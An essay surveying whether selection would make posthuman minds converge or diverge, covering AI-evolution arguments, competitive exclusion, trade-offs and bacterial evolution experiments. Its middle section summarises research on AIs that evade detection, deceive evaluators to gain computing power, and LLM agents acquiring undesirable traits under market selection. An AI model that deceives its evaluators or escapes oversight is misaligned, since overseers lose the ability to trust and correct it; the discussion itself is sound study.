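His other example was a tiny machine whose blueprint is encrypted so that any change ruins all of it. Heritable errors could then arise only in assembly, and he imagined an error that let a machine copy itself in 999.99999 seconds instead of 1,000. Its lineage would need about 660 million doublings to grow from 1% of the population to half. A single atom doubled 266 times gives about 10⁸⁰ atoms, roughly as many as the visible universe contains, so the machines would run out of matter before selection had any noticeable effect.

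Yudkowsky concluded that evolution builds complex adaptations only if inheritance is accurate over long periods, traits stay correlated with reproduction, and births frequently replace a significant fraction of the population. A comment under his essay accepts that complex structures may require these conditions, but points out that selection can matter without building any. Suppose self-copying machines contain a circuit that eventually stops them from copying. If one mutant's offspring lack the circuit, they multiply without limit, and a single step of selection has turned a useful product into a disaster. By the same reasoning, a rare kind of colonist that puts all its resources into expansion would eventually dominate the frontier.

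Yudkowsky's argument has a serious gap when applied to posthumans. Designed minds already have complex abilities, so selection doesn't need to create any and only has to favour the minds that choose to make more copies. If one mind in a hundred always makes two successors and the rest make one, the minds that make two will be more than half the population after seven generations. Selection would make the survivors alike in their willingness to reproduce, but it need not affect their hardware or most of their other aims.

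*Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, an online essay, answers Yudkowsky's point about death by arguing that hardware wears out. A machine civilization has to keep replacing its parts, and some variants will be better than others at getting themselves maintained and reproduced, even inside what looks like a single machine. The essay argues that evolution could fail to occur only if none of quadrillions of variants ever had an advantage.

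Wear does cause turnover. If parts last ten years, 462 generations take less than 5,000 years. But selection also requires heritable variants, and variants aren't inherited if a factory makes every replacement from one archived blueprint. An advantage greater than zero may also be far too small to matter, as with the slightly faster machine. The essay stresses that advantages are unstable, because the same code can help in one setting and do harm in another. This makes it harder for the effects of selection to accumulate. A trait that gains 1% in one generation and loses 1% in the next ends up almost exactly where it started.

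### Populations that are more or less Darwinian

In a 2009 book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that populations can be Darwinian to different degrees. He compared them along several dimensions, including how accurately individuals reproduce, how smoothly fitness varies between similar designs, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Smoothness matters because gradual change works badly if most small alterations are fatal. Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic are close to the theory's central case. Boudry and Friederich's list of marginal cases includes empires, which grow at different rates but have no clear moments of reproduction, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves but don't mutate.

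Boudry and Friederich use this idea against Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary in their algorithms, data and computing resources. Developers adapt new systems from old ones, and systems that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace others. He expects competition among companies and armies to favour AIs with weaker constraints, because an AI that merely avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it. This could produce selfish machines even if nobody wanted them. Many generations of AI could pass in a human lifetime, so even a modest advantage might have time to spread.

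Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection, but deny that this makes selfishness likely. Dogs meet those conditions too, and breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive dogs from reproducing. A population is domesticated in this sense when people control its reproduction, and feral when it regains control. People have also bred dogs to fight, so domesticated populations aren't always harmless. But the outcome depends on what the breeders want, and people currently decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw.

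The analogy between AI and bacteria is also weaker because engineers can replace a whole design at once instead of changing it gradually, and they borrow features from unrelated systems, so lines of descent mix. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise identifies gradient descent as the strongest selection pressure in building today's most powerful systems. This training method repeatedly adjusts a model to improve its score on a chosen objective.

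Competition between companies doesn't necessarily make products dangerous either. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where passengers want safe flights, regulators demand them, and airlines have become much safer while competing hard. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its makers don't understand well how it works. In an essay for general readers with the same title as their paper, Boudry (2025) writes that reading Hendrycks's paper nonetheless made him take evolutionary dangers more seriously. He and Friederich agree that superintelligent AIs could well become domineering if they competed and reproduced without supervision.

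Breeders can select only for what they can observe, which weakens the comparison with dogs. In Harris's model, AIs design their successors and people decide how much computing power each design gets. If deceiving the evaluators gets an AI more copies than its ability alone would, selection produces both ability and deception. Boudry and Friederich had answered an earlier version of this worry by arguing that an AI would have no reason to deceive its breeders unless it already had selfish motives. That reply doesn't work against Harris, because his AIs need no motives. People give more computing power to a design that happens to fool them, just as they do to one that does good work.

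*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models how strictly people would have to breed AIs for selection to favour helpful ones. In the model, an AI either serves people, which reduces its offspring by a fraction *c*, or pursues its own ends. People take away a fraction π of the offspring of any AI they judge to be self-directed. If they judge perfectly, selection favours the helpful kind only if π is greater than *c*. Mistakes raise the necessary penalty. If helpfulness reduces offspring by 5% and people catch only half of the self-directed AIs, the penalty has to exceed 10%, even if they never punish a helpful one.

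*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports a small experiment in which each run starts with 20 agents built on a language model and told, with small variations, to act as an arithmetic-answering service. The experimenters replace each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose instructions are a mutated copy of a parent's. The parent is one of the five most profitable agents or, in a comparison version, an agent chosen at random. Some agents developed undesirable traits that the market had not directly rewarded. This supports Hendrycks in that the experimenters selected for profit and got other traits as well. But nobody was inspecting the agents' behaviour or removing badly behaved ones, as a breeder would.

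Posthumans may have no one but themselves to design their successors. Boudry and Friederich doubt that this would bring back blind evolution, since a superintelligent AI would probably rather direct its own development than submit to a "bumbling process". But a mind that can plan its own successors may be unable to control its rivals' plans. If several independent minds design their own successors and some leave more than others, selection acts on the whole group even though every change was deliberate. To prevent this, the minds would have to agree on limits and enforce them.

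### What foresight does to variety

Blind evolution can reach a new design only through intermediate designs that work. Suppose a better design requires five changes, each useless alone, and each occurs by accident in one copy in a hundred million. All five appear together in about one copy in 10⁴⁰, so evolution will almost never find the design, whereas an engineer who understands it can make all five changes at once. Blind lineages with different starting points may therefore keep different, merely adequate designs, while designers can switch to the best one. This favours convergence, provided the designers agree on what is best. Borrowing also favours convergence, because a good idea can spread to unrelated lineages without any of them dying out.

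Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare mathematically how quickly populations adapt to a changed environment in three ways. With selection alone, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if individuals with the best behaviour are rare at first. If individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned, the delay no longer depends on how rare the best behaviour was. Adaptation is faster still if they also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best, as long as their learning is effective enough. But extra variants bring diminishing returns. Even in the most favourable case, going from 10 variants to 100 helps only about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

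When agents in the model judge their variants by a faulty test, generating more variants makes them converge faster on the wrong behaviour. They improve rapidly according to the test but never reach the behaviour that would serve them best. Civilizations that shared a faulty test could therefore become alike without finding the best design, while those with different faulty tests would arrive at different designs. Selection on actual results can eventually correct such errors, but Lo and Zhao warn that this may be slow.

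Harris shows that self-design doesn't guarantee improvement, because an AI might design a worse successor, which designs a worse one still. To rule this out, he assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. The population then concentrates at the highest fitness that its ancestors' designs can lead to. This is convergence in fitness only, since two very different programs could be equally fit. Because Harris represents possible designs as a tree whose branches never rejoin, his model can't show whether separate lineages would arrive at the same program.

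Foresight can also increase variety. A niche is a set of conditions and resources that can sustain some form. Blind evolution can reach an empty niche only through a series of intermediate forms that each survive. If machines that work at 300 K would fail at 150 K, their descendants may never evolve to work at 30 K, even if there is plenty of unused matter in the cold. A designer who sees the opportunity can build a cold machine from scratch, and has a good reason to do so if the warm places are crowded. But foresight can't create differences between environments, so if every place and resource favours the same machine, good designers will only discover this sooner.

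Even a single designer may want variety if all its descendants face the same risk. In each generation of Lo and Zhao's basic model, one of two actions succeeds, and only individuals that chose it have offspring. Suppose the first action succeeds 70% of the time and successful individuals have two offspring each. A lineage that always chooses the first action dies out the first time that action fails. A lineage that splits 90 to 10 between the first and second actions shrinks by about 7% per generation in the long run, while one that splits 70 to 30 grows by nearly 9%, the best possible rate.

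In this model, identical individuals can produce the split by choosing at random, so one design is enough. The designer needs two designs only when the choice must be built in, as with hardware that can withstand great heat or great cold but not both.

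## When selection leaves one form and when many

In the simplest model of natural selection, only one form survives. So even if selection acts on posthumans, anyone arguing for divergence still has to explain why many forms would survive.

The model gives each form *i* a fixed score *s*ᵢ for how well it competes. Its share of the population is then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}}$$

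where β is the strength of selection. If all forms start out equally common and the score is the rate at which a lineage grows, β is just the number of generations that have passed. With three forms that score 1.00, 0.99 and 0.50, the shares are as follows.

| Score | β = 10 | β = 100 | β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52% | 73% | 99.995% |
| 0.99 | 47% | 27% | 0.005% |
| 0.50 | 0.35% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

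A little selection removes the bad form, but removing the weaker of the two good ones takes far more. The scoring alone determines which form wins, so separate civilizations with the same scoring would end up with the same form, provided each had tried it.

Two forms with exactly the same score keep equal shares however strong selection becomes. But the formula leaves out chance. If each generation consists of copies of randomly chosen members of the previous one, two tied forms that each start as half of a population of 1,000 coexist for about 1,400 generations on average before one disappears. In a population of a trillion, they would last about a billion times as long.

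Variety can also persist in traits that don't affect the score. Two programs may multiply the same numbers in the same steps but have different variable names. A mind's taste in music could also have no effect on its success, and a thousand yes-or-no traits of this kind allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Whether these count as different forms depends on what the observer compares. Traits that seem irrelevant can also lower the score slightly. If storing a large music collection lowers a mind's score by 0.001, the effect is small at β = 10, but at β = 1,000 it cuts that mind's share relative to an otherwise identical rival by a factor of 2.7.

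Slack is the amount by which a form can fall short of the best and still survive. Suppose a trait has an ideal value, and a mind whose trait differs from the ideal by *x* loses ½*λx*² from its score. With slack ε, it survives as long as *x* is no greater than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda}}$$

Cutting slack a hundredfold therefore narrows the tolerable range of each trait tenfold. If minds differ in ten independent traits of this kind, the range of possible designs shrinks by a factor of about ten billion. Strong competition quickly removes the variety that slack can preserve.

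Arctic plants may be a natural example of slack. Savile (1960), in *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, reported that severe physical conditions in the Arctic frequently override competition, and that related species with extremely similar requirements often live side by side. If accidents kept a posthuman population well below the number its resources could support, nearly equal forms might also persist together.

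Slack can't explain most of the variety on Earth, where competition has often been intense. Other explanations drop the assumption that every form has one fixed score.

### One niche, one winner

Ecologists have their own version of the simple model. In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, Hardin (1960) stated it as "Complete competitors cannot coexist" and admitted that all four words were ambiguous. Roughly, he meant that if two populations live in the same place, occupy exactly the same niche and don't interbreed, the one that multiplies even slightly faster eventually eliminates the other.

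Hardin illustrated this with a savings bank that pays one depositor 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, in proportion to what each depositor holds. The confiscations stand for the limited resources of any environment. If the depositors start with equal sums, the poorer one has only a penny left after about 190,000 years. Hardin regarded such periods as short on a geological scale, but for minds that replace themselves every million years, 190,000 generations would take longer than the universe has existed.

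Hardin ruled out ties with what he called the axiom of inequality, that no two real things or processes are precisely equal. This is reasonable for beetles, whose rates of reproduction depend on countless details, but less so for software, because two different programs can take exactly the same number of steps.

The competitive exclusion principle is hard to test. If two similar species coexist, its defenders can always suppose that they differ in some way nobody has noticed. Hardin accepted this and compared the principle to Newton's first law, which physicists also test only as part of a larger theory. The principle therefore can't predict how many kinds of posthuman there will be until someone has worked out how many niches there are. Even a single niche doesn't determine which form wins. Hardin cited Thomas Park's work with two species of flour beetle, in which one species always eliminated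 the other, but the surviving species varied.

*The Paradox of the Plankton* (Hutchinson, 1961) describes an apparent exception to the competitive exclusion principle. Many species of microscopic algae live together in fairly uniform water and need much the same nutrients, which are very scarce in summer. The principle predicts that one species will outcompete the rest. Hutchinson reasoned that the principle follows mathematically from its assumptions, so if the objections to it are sound, at least one assumption must be false. Most critics appeared to doubt that populations ever reach the equilibrium the principle requires.

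In the bank example, if the two depositors swapped interest rates every 50,000 years, neither would ever run out of money. But if one had the better rate for even slightly more of the time, the other would still lose everything, only more slowly. Changing conditions can therefore delay the loss of variety for a very long time without preventing it, unless something else favours whichever form is falling behind.

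### Specialists and generalists

Different tasks or places can provide several niches, but only if no single form is best in all of them. Suppose two tasks are equally common. One specialist scores 1.0 on the first and 0.2 on the second, another has these scores reversed, and a generalist scores 0.7 on both.

| | First task | Second task | Average with random tasks | Score on its better task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
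| First specialist | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Second specialist | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Generalist | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If every form must take tasks at random, the generalist outscores the specialists 0.7 to 0.6, and the population ends up with one form even though there are two tasks. If each form can find its own task, the specialists score 1.0 and replace the generalist. A specialist still beats the generalist as long as it finds the right task more than 62.5% of the time. But if searching for the task lowers a specialist's score of 1.0 by more than 0.3, the generalist wins again.

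The example is a simple case of an analysis that Richard Levins developed in the 1960s. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) plotted each possible form as a point, with its fitness in one environment on the horizontal axis and its fitness in the other on the vertical. A straight line between the two specialists passes through (0.6, 0.6), and the generalist lies beyond it. Biologists call this a weak trade-off because a form gives up little in one environment to gain in the other. If the generalist scored only 0.5 on each task, it would lie inside the line and the trade-off would be strong. Levins expected weak trade-offs when the environments differ little relative to the range of conditions an individual can tolerate, and strong ones when they differ greatly.

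With a strong trade-off, the outcome depends on how individuals encounter the environments. If every individual faces both tasks many times in its lifetime, the type with the highest average score eliminates the others. When the first task makes up 60% of the work, its specialist wins with an average of 0.68, compared with 0.52 for the other specialist and 0.5 for the generalist.

Now suppose everyone faces the first task in one generation and the second in the next. A lineage of one specialist multiplies by 1.0 and then by 0.2, equivalent to 0.45 per generation. The generalist manages 0.5. A lineage that always produces equal numbers of both specialists does better than either, with 0.6 in every generation. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (Donaldson Matasci, 2008) gives the general rule that long-term growth depends on the ordinary average when conditions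 vary among individuals, and on the geometric average when they vary for the whole population from one generation to the next.

Levins reached similar conclusions from three models that simplified different things, and he described the truth as "the intersection of independent lies". All three support his claim that uncertain environments favour a broad range of abilities in a population, while varied but predictable ones favour specialization. Even so, the shape of the trade-off alone is not a reliable guide to which strategy will win. *Population dynamics of generalist/specialist strategies in the feast-famine cycles* (2025) models cells that grow when nutrients are plentiful and die off when they are scarce. With the same trade-off between nutrients, either generalists or specialists could win depending on other parameters, partly because the cells also faced a trade-off between growing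 fast in good times and surviving bad ones.

*Live Where You Thrive* (Ravigné, Dieckmann and Olivieri, 2009) models organisms that can evolve both their abilities and their choice of habitat. In these models, even a weak trade-off leads to specialists, unless genetic constraints prevent it. Selection can produce one specialist or two, depending partly on what limits the population.

Suppose two specialists score 1.00 and 0.99 on their own tasks. If there are 500 posts for each task, the population settles at 500 of each kind, because the first kind is worse at the second kind's task. If the only limit is a shared supply of energy for 1,000 minds, the first kind gains about 1% on the second in each generation. The second kind then falls from half the population to 1% in about 460 generations, even though the two never do the same work. So posthumans with different occupations won't necessarily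 coexist unless each occupation has a separate limit, so that a kind that is already common gains little by becoming more common.

*Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes* (2013) reports a simulation in which organisms evolve to use several resources. With the most severe trade-offs, the population produced roughly one specialist per resource. Even when skill at using a resource carried no penalty, the population split into two stable lineages on average. Scarcity encouraged the split, and specialists evolved only in populations above a certain size. Variety might therefore not arise naturally among a handful of planet-sized minds, although a designer could still create specialists.

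### The advantage of being rare

If there are separate posts to fill, a specialist does best when few others share its specialty. This is frequency-dependent selection, in which a form's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. Such selection preserves variety only if it helps rare forms more than common ones.

Suppose two kinds of mind use different energy sources, and crowding lowers each kind's score to 1 minus its share of the population. A kind with 90% of the population scores 0.1, and its rare rival scores 0.9. The rare kind therefore grows until each has half the population and their scores are equal.

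Stronger selection can make this mixture more stable. Suppose the ratio of the two kinds is multiplied in each generation by *e* raised to β times the difference in their scores. At β = 0.1, the common kind needs about 50 generations to fall from 90% to 55%. At β = 2, it falls to 64.5% in one generation and 50.4% in two. Raising β magnified the leader's advantage in the model with fixed scores, but here the leader has no lasting advantage, so stronger selection corrects any imbalance sooner. It also removes inferior versions of each kind more quickly.

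Very strong selection can destroy the mixture. At β = 10, each generation reacts so strongly to the crowding of the previous one that the population swings between 99.3% of one kind and 99.3% of the other. In a population of a hundred, the rare kind would average less than one individual, so it would probably die out within a few swings. Minds that could predict the imbalance might avoid this by changing their numbers more gradually.

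Frequency dependence can also favour the common form. If minds benefit from sharing languages or spare parts with their neighbours, each kind may do better as it becomes more common. Whichever kind starts with more than half the population then takes over, and stronger selection makes this happen faster. Only one form remains, but it may not be the better one, because the starting numbers determine which form wins.

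Replying to Bostrom in 1998, Yudkowsky argued that balanced forces and negative feedback are fragile, and that life evolves only in the rare places that have them. He added that any trade-offs and checks and balances posthumans had would not be the ones people know. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that today's ecological balances will survive. But when rare forms have an advantage, a mixture is less fragile, because that advantage restores the balance after a disturbance. Whether posthumans would face limits that create such an advantage is the main uncertainty.

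### Clones and parasites

Parasites could also give rare forms an advantage. Leitl warned that shared components would make a civilization of clones more vulnerable, because an attacker that found a flaw in one component could exploit every mind that used it. Minds with their own working version of that component would survive and take over.

In a simple epidemic model, suppose each infected machine passes a parasite on to five others before someone repairs it. If all the machines are alike, the parasite eventually infects more than 99% of a large population. If there are ten equally common kinds and the parasite can infect only one of them, each infected machine passes it on to 0.5 others on average, and a typical outbreak ends after about two infections.

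Surviving one parasite doesn't guarantee lasting variety. If only one resistant kind survives, it becomes the next monoculture. Variety lasts only if new parasites keep appearing and do best against whichever kind is most common. Leitl expected this sort of coevolution. He also assumed that a flaw would affect all the clones, that it could spread faster than anyone repaired it, and that no check would stop altered code from running.

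Yudkowsky argues that the complexity of the attacks a civilization must withstand grows with the logarithm of its computing power, so squaring that power would only double the complexity. A clone civilization could therefore grow enormously without needing much more protection.

That argument assumes blind errors and no deliberate attacks. A parasite that can build on partial success needs only about 200 attempts to find a 100-bit string, instead of 10³⁰. The argument also assumes that a defence does not need to be more complex than the attack it stops. This may be true of a checksum that rejects altered programs, but it is less likely to be true of a defence against valid messages that exploit a flaw in the original design.

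This stemmed from a disagreement about design. As Yudkowsky understood him, Leitl believed that anything an intelligence designed was inherently fragile, however intelligent the designer, because the failure of one part could destroy the whole. Yudkowsky thought this was true only of human designers, who are slow and can attend to only one thing at a time. But he conceded that competition like that in immune systems might "promote the value of 'difference', as such".

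Participants in Bugtraq, a computer security mailing list, had a similar argument about real computers in June 1999. In *Re: Diversity*, one correspondent compared uniform computer systems to a single-crop farm, which one virus can put out of business. Ian Carr-de Avelon, quoted by Ethan Benatan, replied that farmers have reasons for planting one crop and buy pesticides to protect it, just as computer owners buy virus scanners instead of designing another system. In the epidemic example, repairs fast enough to cut the number of new infections from five to below one would stop the parasite even in a population of clones.

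Whether parasites produce variety therefore depends on how many resources variety takes compared with other defences. If the second-best hardware is only 1% slower, using it for half the population loses about 0.5% of the total computing power, which is a small loss for protection against a fatal flaw. If it is a hundred times slower, nearly any other defence takes fewer resources. Software can vary with less loss, for instance by arranging its parts differently in each machine's memory, so that an attack written for one arrangement fails on the others. Parasites might therefore create many variants that differ in trivial ways and think exactly alike.

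### A mind that can copy any strategy

Trade-offs and frequency dependence no longer preserve many forms if one ability brings success against every rival and in every niche. General intelligence might be such an ability. People can't outrun a tiger or outswim a dolphin, but they can build cars and submarines. If a more intelligent mind can do everything a less intelligent one can, and more, with negligible extra resources, then greater intelligence is always an advantage, whatever the rest of the population is doing. A sufficiently intelligent mind would do each specialist's job as well as that specialist, and would move to whichever source of energy was less crowded. It could use any number of specialized programs while remaining a single form.

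The argument requires some competitors to be better than others at copying. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers a more equal case, in which people compete with AI systems whose aims conflict with theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain long-term influence, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. Under this assumption, a group with 10% of the resources could keep roughly 10% of the influence. If everyone can copy everyone else, strategies may become alike while groups with different aims all survive.

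Wei Dai commented that people might be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. If this is right, strategies spread mainly from less intelligent minds to more intelligent ones, which makes the case for a single winner much stronger.

That case still requires a general mind to lose less by supporting its extra abilities than specialists lose by being inflexible. In the example with two tasks, suppose those abilities lower the general mind's score on each task from 1 to 1 − *c*. If specialists always find their own tasks without losing any score, they beat the general mind however small *c* is. If they end up with the wrong task 5% of the time, they average 0.96, and the general mind wins as long as *c* is below 0.04.

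Intelligence may also bring diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of a mind's computing power adds 0.1 to its score, while the energy needed to run each unit of computing power subtracts 0.001. The best size is then about 144 units. Where energy is scarcer and each unit subtracts 0.01, the best size is about 14 units, so regions with scarce and plentiful energy would favour different minds. In a later paper on machines that improve their own designs, Yudkowsky identified the returns on investing in better thinking as the key issue. If each improvement makes the next one easy enough, there may be no best size short of the physical limits. Nobody knows how these returns behave far above human intelligence.

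General-purpose AI models have recently taken over many tasks that once needed specialized programs, which gives the argument some support. But developers still offer smaller, cheaper models for simple work, which suggests that extra intelligence isn't always worth paying for.

A single winner also requires that position confer no lasting advantage. A mind may understand how its rival came to control the only good orbit around a star and still be unable to do the same, because the orbit is taken. Distance has a similar effect. Leitl argued in 1998 that the resources needed for signalling might make it impractical to fetch a skill from far away, and that a mind would also have to fit the skill into its own structure. Position almost certainly confers an advantage in the short term, but over longer periods a much more intelligent mind might buy or conquer its rivals' positions. Advantages of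 position also protect whoever is already there. They can therefore preserve existing variety without creating any, and they preserve uniformity if copies of one design arrive everywhere first.

The remaining condition is full generality, meaning that a more intelligent mind can match every less intelligent specialist at its specialty. People don't meet it, since a higher score on an intelligence test doesn't make someone better at every intellectual task. Machines may come closer, because they can load a skill from a file or build a specialist when they need one.

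Generality is much less plausible for hardware. A mind running at 30 K may fully understand how a rival at 300 K works, but it can't match the rival's speed without adding radiator area or running hotter, which takes more energy per erasure. If intelligence can copy every strategy that depends on software, the likely result is one kind of mind running on several kinds of hardware, which is the opposite of Leitl's picture.

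## What evolving microbes and programs have shown

In theory, trade-offs, crowding and separate limits can each preserve many forms. To find out how often this happens when nobody plans it, biologists start a population from a single type, let it multiply and see whether it splits into several types. Bacteria are convenient because they go through several generations a day and survive freezing, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants. Computer scientists run similar tests on programs that copy themselves.

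The substrate stays fixed in all these experiments. The bacteria in a flask share one basic chemistry, and the programs in a simulation run on one kind of simulated processor. The results can therefore show whether selection produces several forms on a single substrate and whether separate populations evolve the same forms, but they provide almost no evidence about whether one kind of hardware is best.

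### Still and shaken vials

In the late 1990s Paul Rainey and Michael Travisano grew *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a common bacterium, in vials of nutrient broth. Each population started from a single cell of a type that forms smooth colonies. They left some vials still and shook the others to keep them mixed. Within days the still vials contained three main types. The smooth type lived in the broth, a "wrinkly spreader" formed a mat on the surface, where oxygen was plentiful, and a "fuzzy spreader" seemed to live at the bottom. Researchers later found that the fuzzy type forms rafts at the surface that keep sinking and re-forming, according to the review *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations*. No visibly different types appeared in the shaken vials.

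Rainey and Travisano then tested whether the variety depended on the still conditions. They sampled ten populations that had already diversified and used each sample to start two new populations, one in a still vial and one in a shaken vial. Over the next two weeks, the still populations kept their variety, while the shaken ones quickly lost most of it. Selection acted on both, but it preserved several forms only in the still vials, which had several places to live.

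In another test, the experimenters paired the types so that one outnumbered the other about a hundred to one, and ran each of the three pairs twice, with each type in turn as the rare one. In five of the six contests, the rare type multiplied roughly 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast as the common one. In the sixth, fuzzy spreaders could not invade a population of wrinkly spreaders. The wrinkly type loses its advantage when it becomes common because its mat grows too heavy and sinks. The argument for many forms depends on this kind of frequency-dependent selection.

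The same three types appeared in every still vial, in nearly the same sequence. So the populations converged on the same set of forms, even though each one diverged internally. Civilizations that never met could likewise each contain many kinds of mind, with much the same kinds in all of them. The minor types matched less closely, however, and the outcome was far less predictable in vials a hundredth of the size, apparently because a small population produces fewer mutants and its evolution depends more on which ones happen to arise. A civilization of a few enormous minds that varied at random would be similarly unpredictable.

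Populations don't always split into different types when niches are unoccupied. *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a review, reports that only 10% of 1,000 unshaken yeast populations evolved stable pairs of types, one attached to the wall of the chamber and the other growing at the bottom. Early arrivals can also prevent a split. When researchers added a strain that already formed mats to *Pseudomonas* vials before the smooth ancestor, or six hours after it, the ancestor hardly diversified. *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* reports that diversification was also slower when the two species lived together. If posthumans behaved similarly, a lineage that filled the available niches early would leave later ones less room to branch.

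A richer environment doesn't necessarily hold more forms either. In *Ecological constraints on diversification in a model adaptive radiation* (2004), Kassen, Llewellyn and Rainey varied the energy supply and the amount of disturbance in *Pseudomonas* populations and found that diversity was greatest at intermediate levels of both. A civilization with a star's entire energy output might therefore contain fewer kinds of mind than one with less energy.

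These worlds are tiny and artificial, but some evidence comes from more natural conditions. Van Houte, Padfield and colleagues (2020), in *Compost spatial heterogeneity promotes evolutionary diversification of a bacterium*, grew the same species in potting compost. Specialists in particular resources were more likely to evolve when the compost was left alone, and generalists dominated when the experimenters added water and mixed it. This agrees with the theory that specialists must be able to stay where they do well.

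### Twelve flasks of *E. coli*

Richard Lenski tried to remove such opportunities. In 1988 he began the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all from two nearly identical strains. Each lives in a liquid whose only intended food is a little glucose. Every day someone moves about 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows back a hundredfold in about 6.6 doublings. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample. According to the experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025), the populations returned to Michigan State University after 7,000 generations in Texas and restarted at generation 82,000 in September 2025. By late November they had reached 82,500.

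The twelve populations have become alike in several respects. All of them produce much larger cells than their ancestor did, which Lenski had not expected, since smaller cells have more surface for their size with which to absorb scarce food. According to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, three genes have acquired lasting mutations in all twelve populations, though the exact mutations almost always differ. *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes, and most of the others are unchanged in most or all of the populations.

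The populations have not reached an optimum, however. The Scientist's *Constant Evolution* reports that Michael Wiser and his colleagues compared nine of them at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations and found that all had continued to improve, though at different rates. They improved even more than Wiser's model had predicted, in which fitness rises ever more slowly but never levels off. If bacteria with one food source are still improving after 60,000 generations, a best design may exist without any lineage reaching it by blind search.

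Even when selection rewards similar things, populations can differ in other ways. Tanush Jagdish tested how bacteria from the experiment grew on 15 foods they hadn't evolved with, and found both convergence and divergence. In a 2026 preprint, Joao Ascensao and colleagues studied two of the populations over 50,000 generations and found that the role of luck in reproduction had evolved differently in each. As a result, an equally useful mutation is now about twice as likely to establish itself in one population as in the other. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment lists both studies.

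Traits that make no difference to success can still disappear. In the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, half of the bacterial populations descend from a strain that forms white colonies on a certain kind of plate, and half from one that forms red colonies. The trait has no effect on growth in the experiment's flasks. At generation 80,000, Alexa Morton, who managed the daily transfers, noticed a single red colony among a hundred or so white ones in one of the white populations. By 80,500 about half were red, and at 80,767 she counted 54 red colonies and no white ones, as she reported on the experiment's website. Genome sequencing of colonies from generation 80,500 ruled out contamination. The red mutation had presumably occurred in a cell that also carried a useful mutation, and spread with it. Bacteria in these flasks inherit their whole genome from one parent. If minds are also copied whole,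 the neutral traits of other lineages will disappear whenever one lineage takes over.

### Living on a rival's waste

The researchers designed the experiment to have a single niche, so the principle of competitive exclusion predicts one winner in each flask. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, tested this by sequencing DNA from 1,440 frozen samples, one for every 500 generations of each of the twelve populations. Markov (2017), in *Evolution in an unchanging environment*, explains that in a population with one winner, a useful mutation either spreads to every cell or dies out. Many of the flasks instead showed signs of a split, with mutations rising to a certain level and hovering around it, in some cases for tens of thousands of generations, while further mutations spread through only part of the population.

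Nine of the twelve populations had split into two lineages that lived side by side for tens of thousands of generations, according to *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community*. The best-studied pair, called L and S after the large and small colonies they form, shows how one food can support two types. L grows faster on glucose but releases acetate, which S is better at using once the glucose has run out.

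*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* (Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues, 2023) traces this to two biochemical constraints. Faster growth on glucose makes a cell release more acetate and switch to acetate more slowly afterwards. As L gets better at growing on glucose, it therefore leaves more acetate for S and becomes less able to consume that acetate itself. The two types coexisted for more than 14,000 generations of continued evolution, and no third type appeared that could use both foods well enough to replace them.

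This is strong evidence that selection can yield several forms on one substrate, because the experimenters had tried to prevent it. It also makes niches harder to count in advance, since the bacteria made the second one themselves. *New Insights into the Effects of Several Environmental Parameters* describes something similar in *Pseudomonas*, whose first colonists use up oxygen in the broth and create the gradient that makes the surface valuable. Posthumans would also produce waste that others might use. In Bradbury's design for a computer around a star, the outer shells would run on waste heat from the inner ones, although one owner could build them all.

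Coexistence can also end after thousands of generations, so seeing two lineages coexist does not show that the arrangement is permanent. *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick, 2015) tracks 42 mutations through the first 20,000 generations of one population. Two lineages coexisted for more than 6,000 generations, helped by frequency-dependent selection, before one died out.

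Not every population needs two types to handle the same conditions. *Trusting the hand that feeds* simulated microbes under a similar routine of regular transfers to fresh food. Two lineages coexisted in 21 of the 44 populations that survived, though in some only temporarily. In the rest, one lineage at a time made up the whole population. Chance can therefore decide whether a population ends up with one form or two, even under identical rules.

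Recent results suggest that the splits in *E. coli* are not just accidents. In a 2024 paper, Ascensao and colleagues separated pairs of coexisting types and let one of each pair evolve alone. The remaining type consistently split in two again. The new partner filled the missing one's niche and shared several of its growth traits, but differed in how it survived once food ran out.

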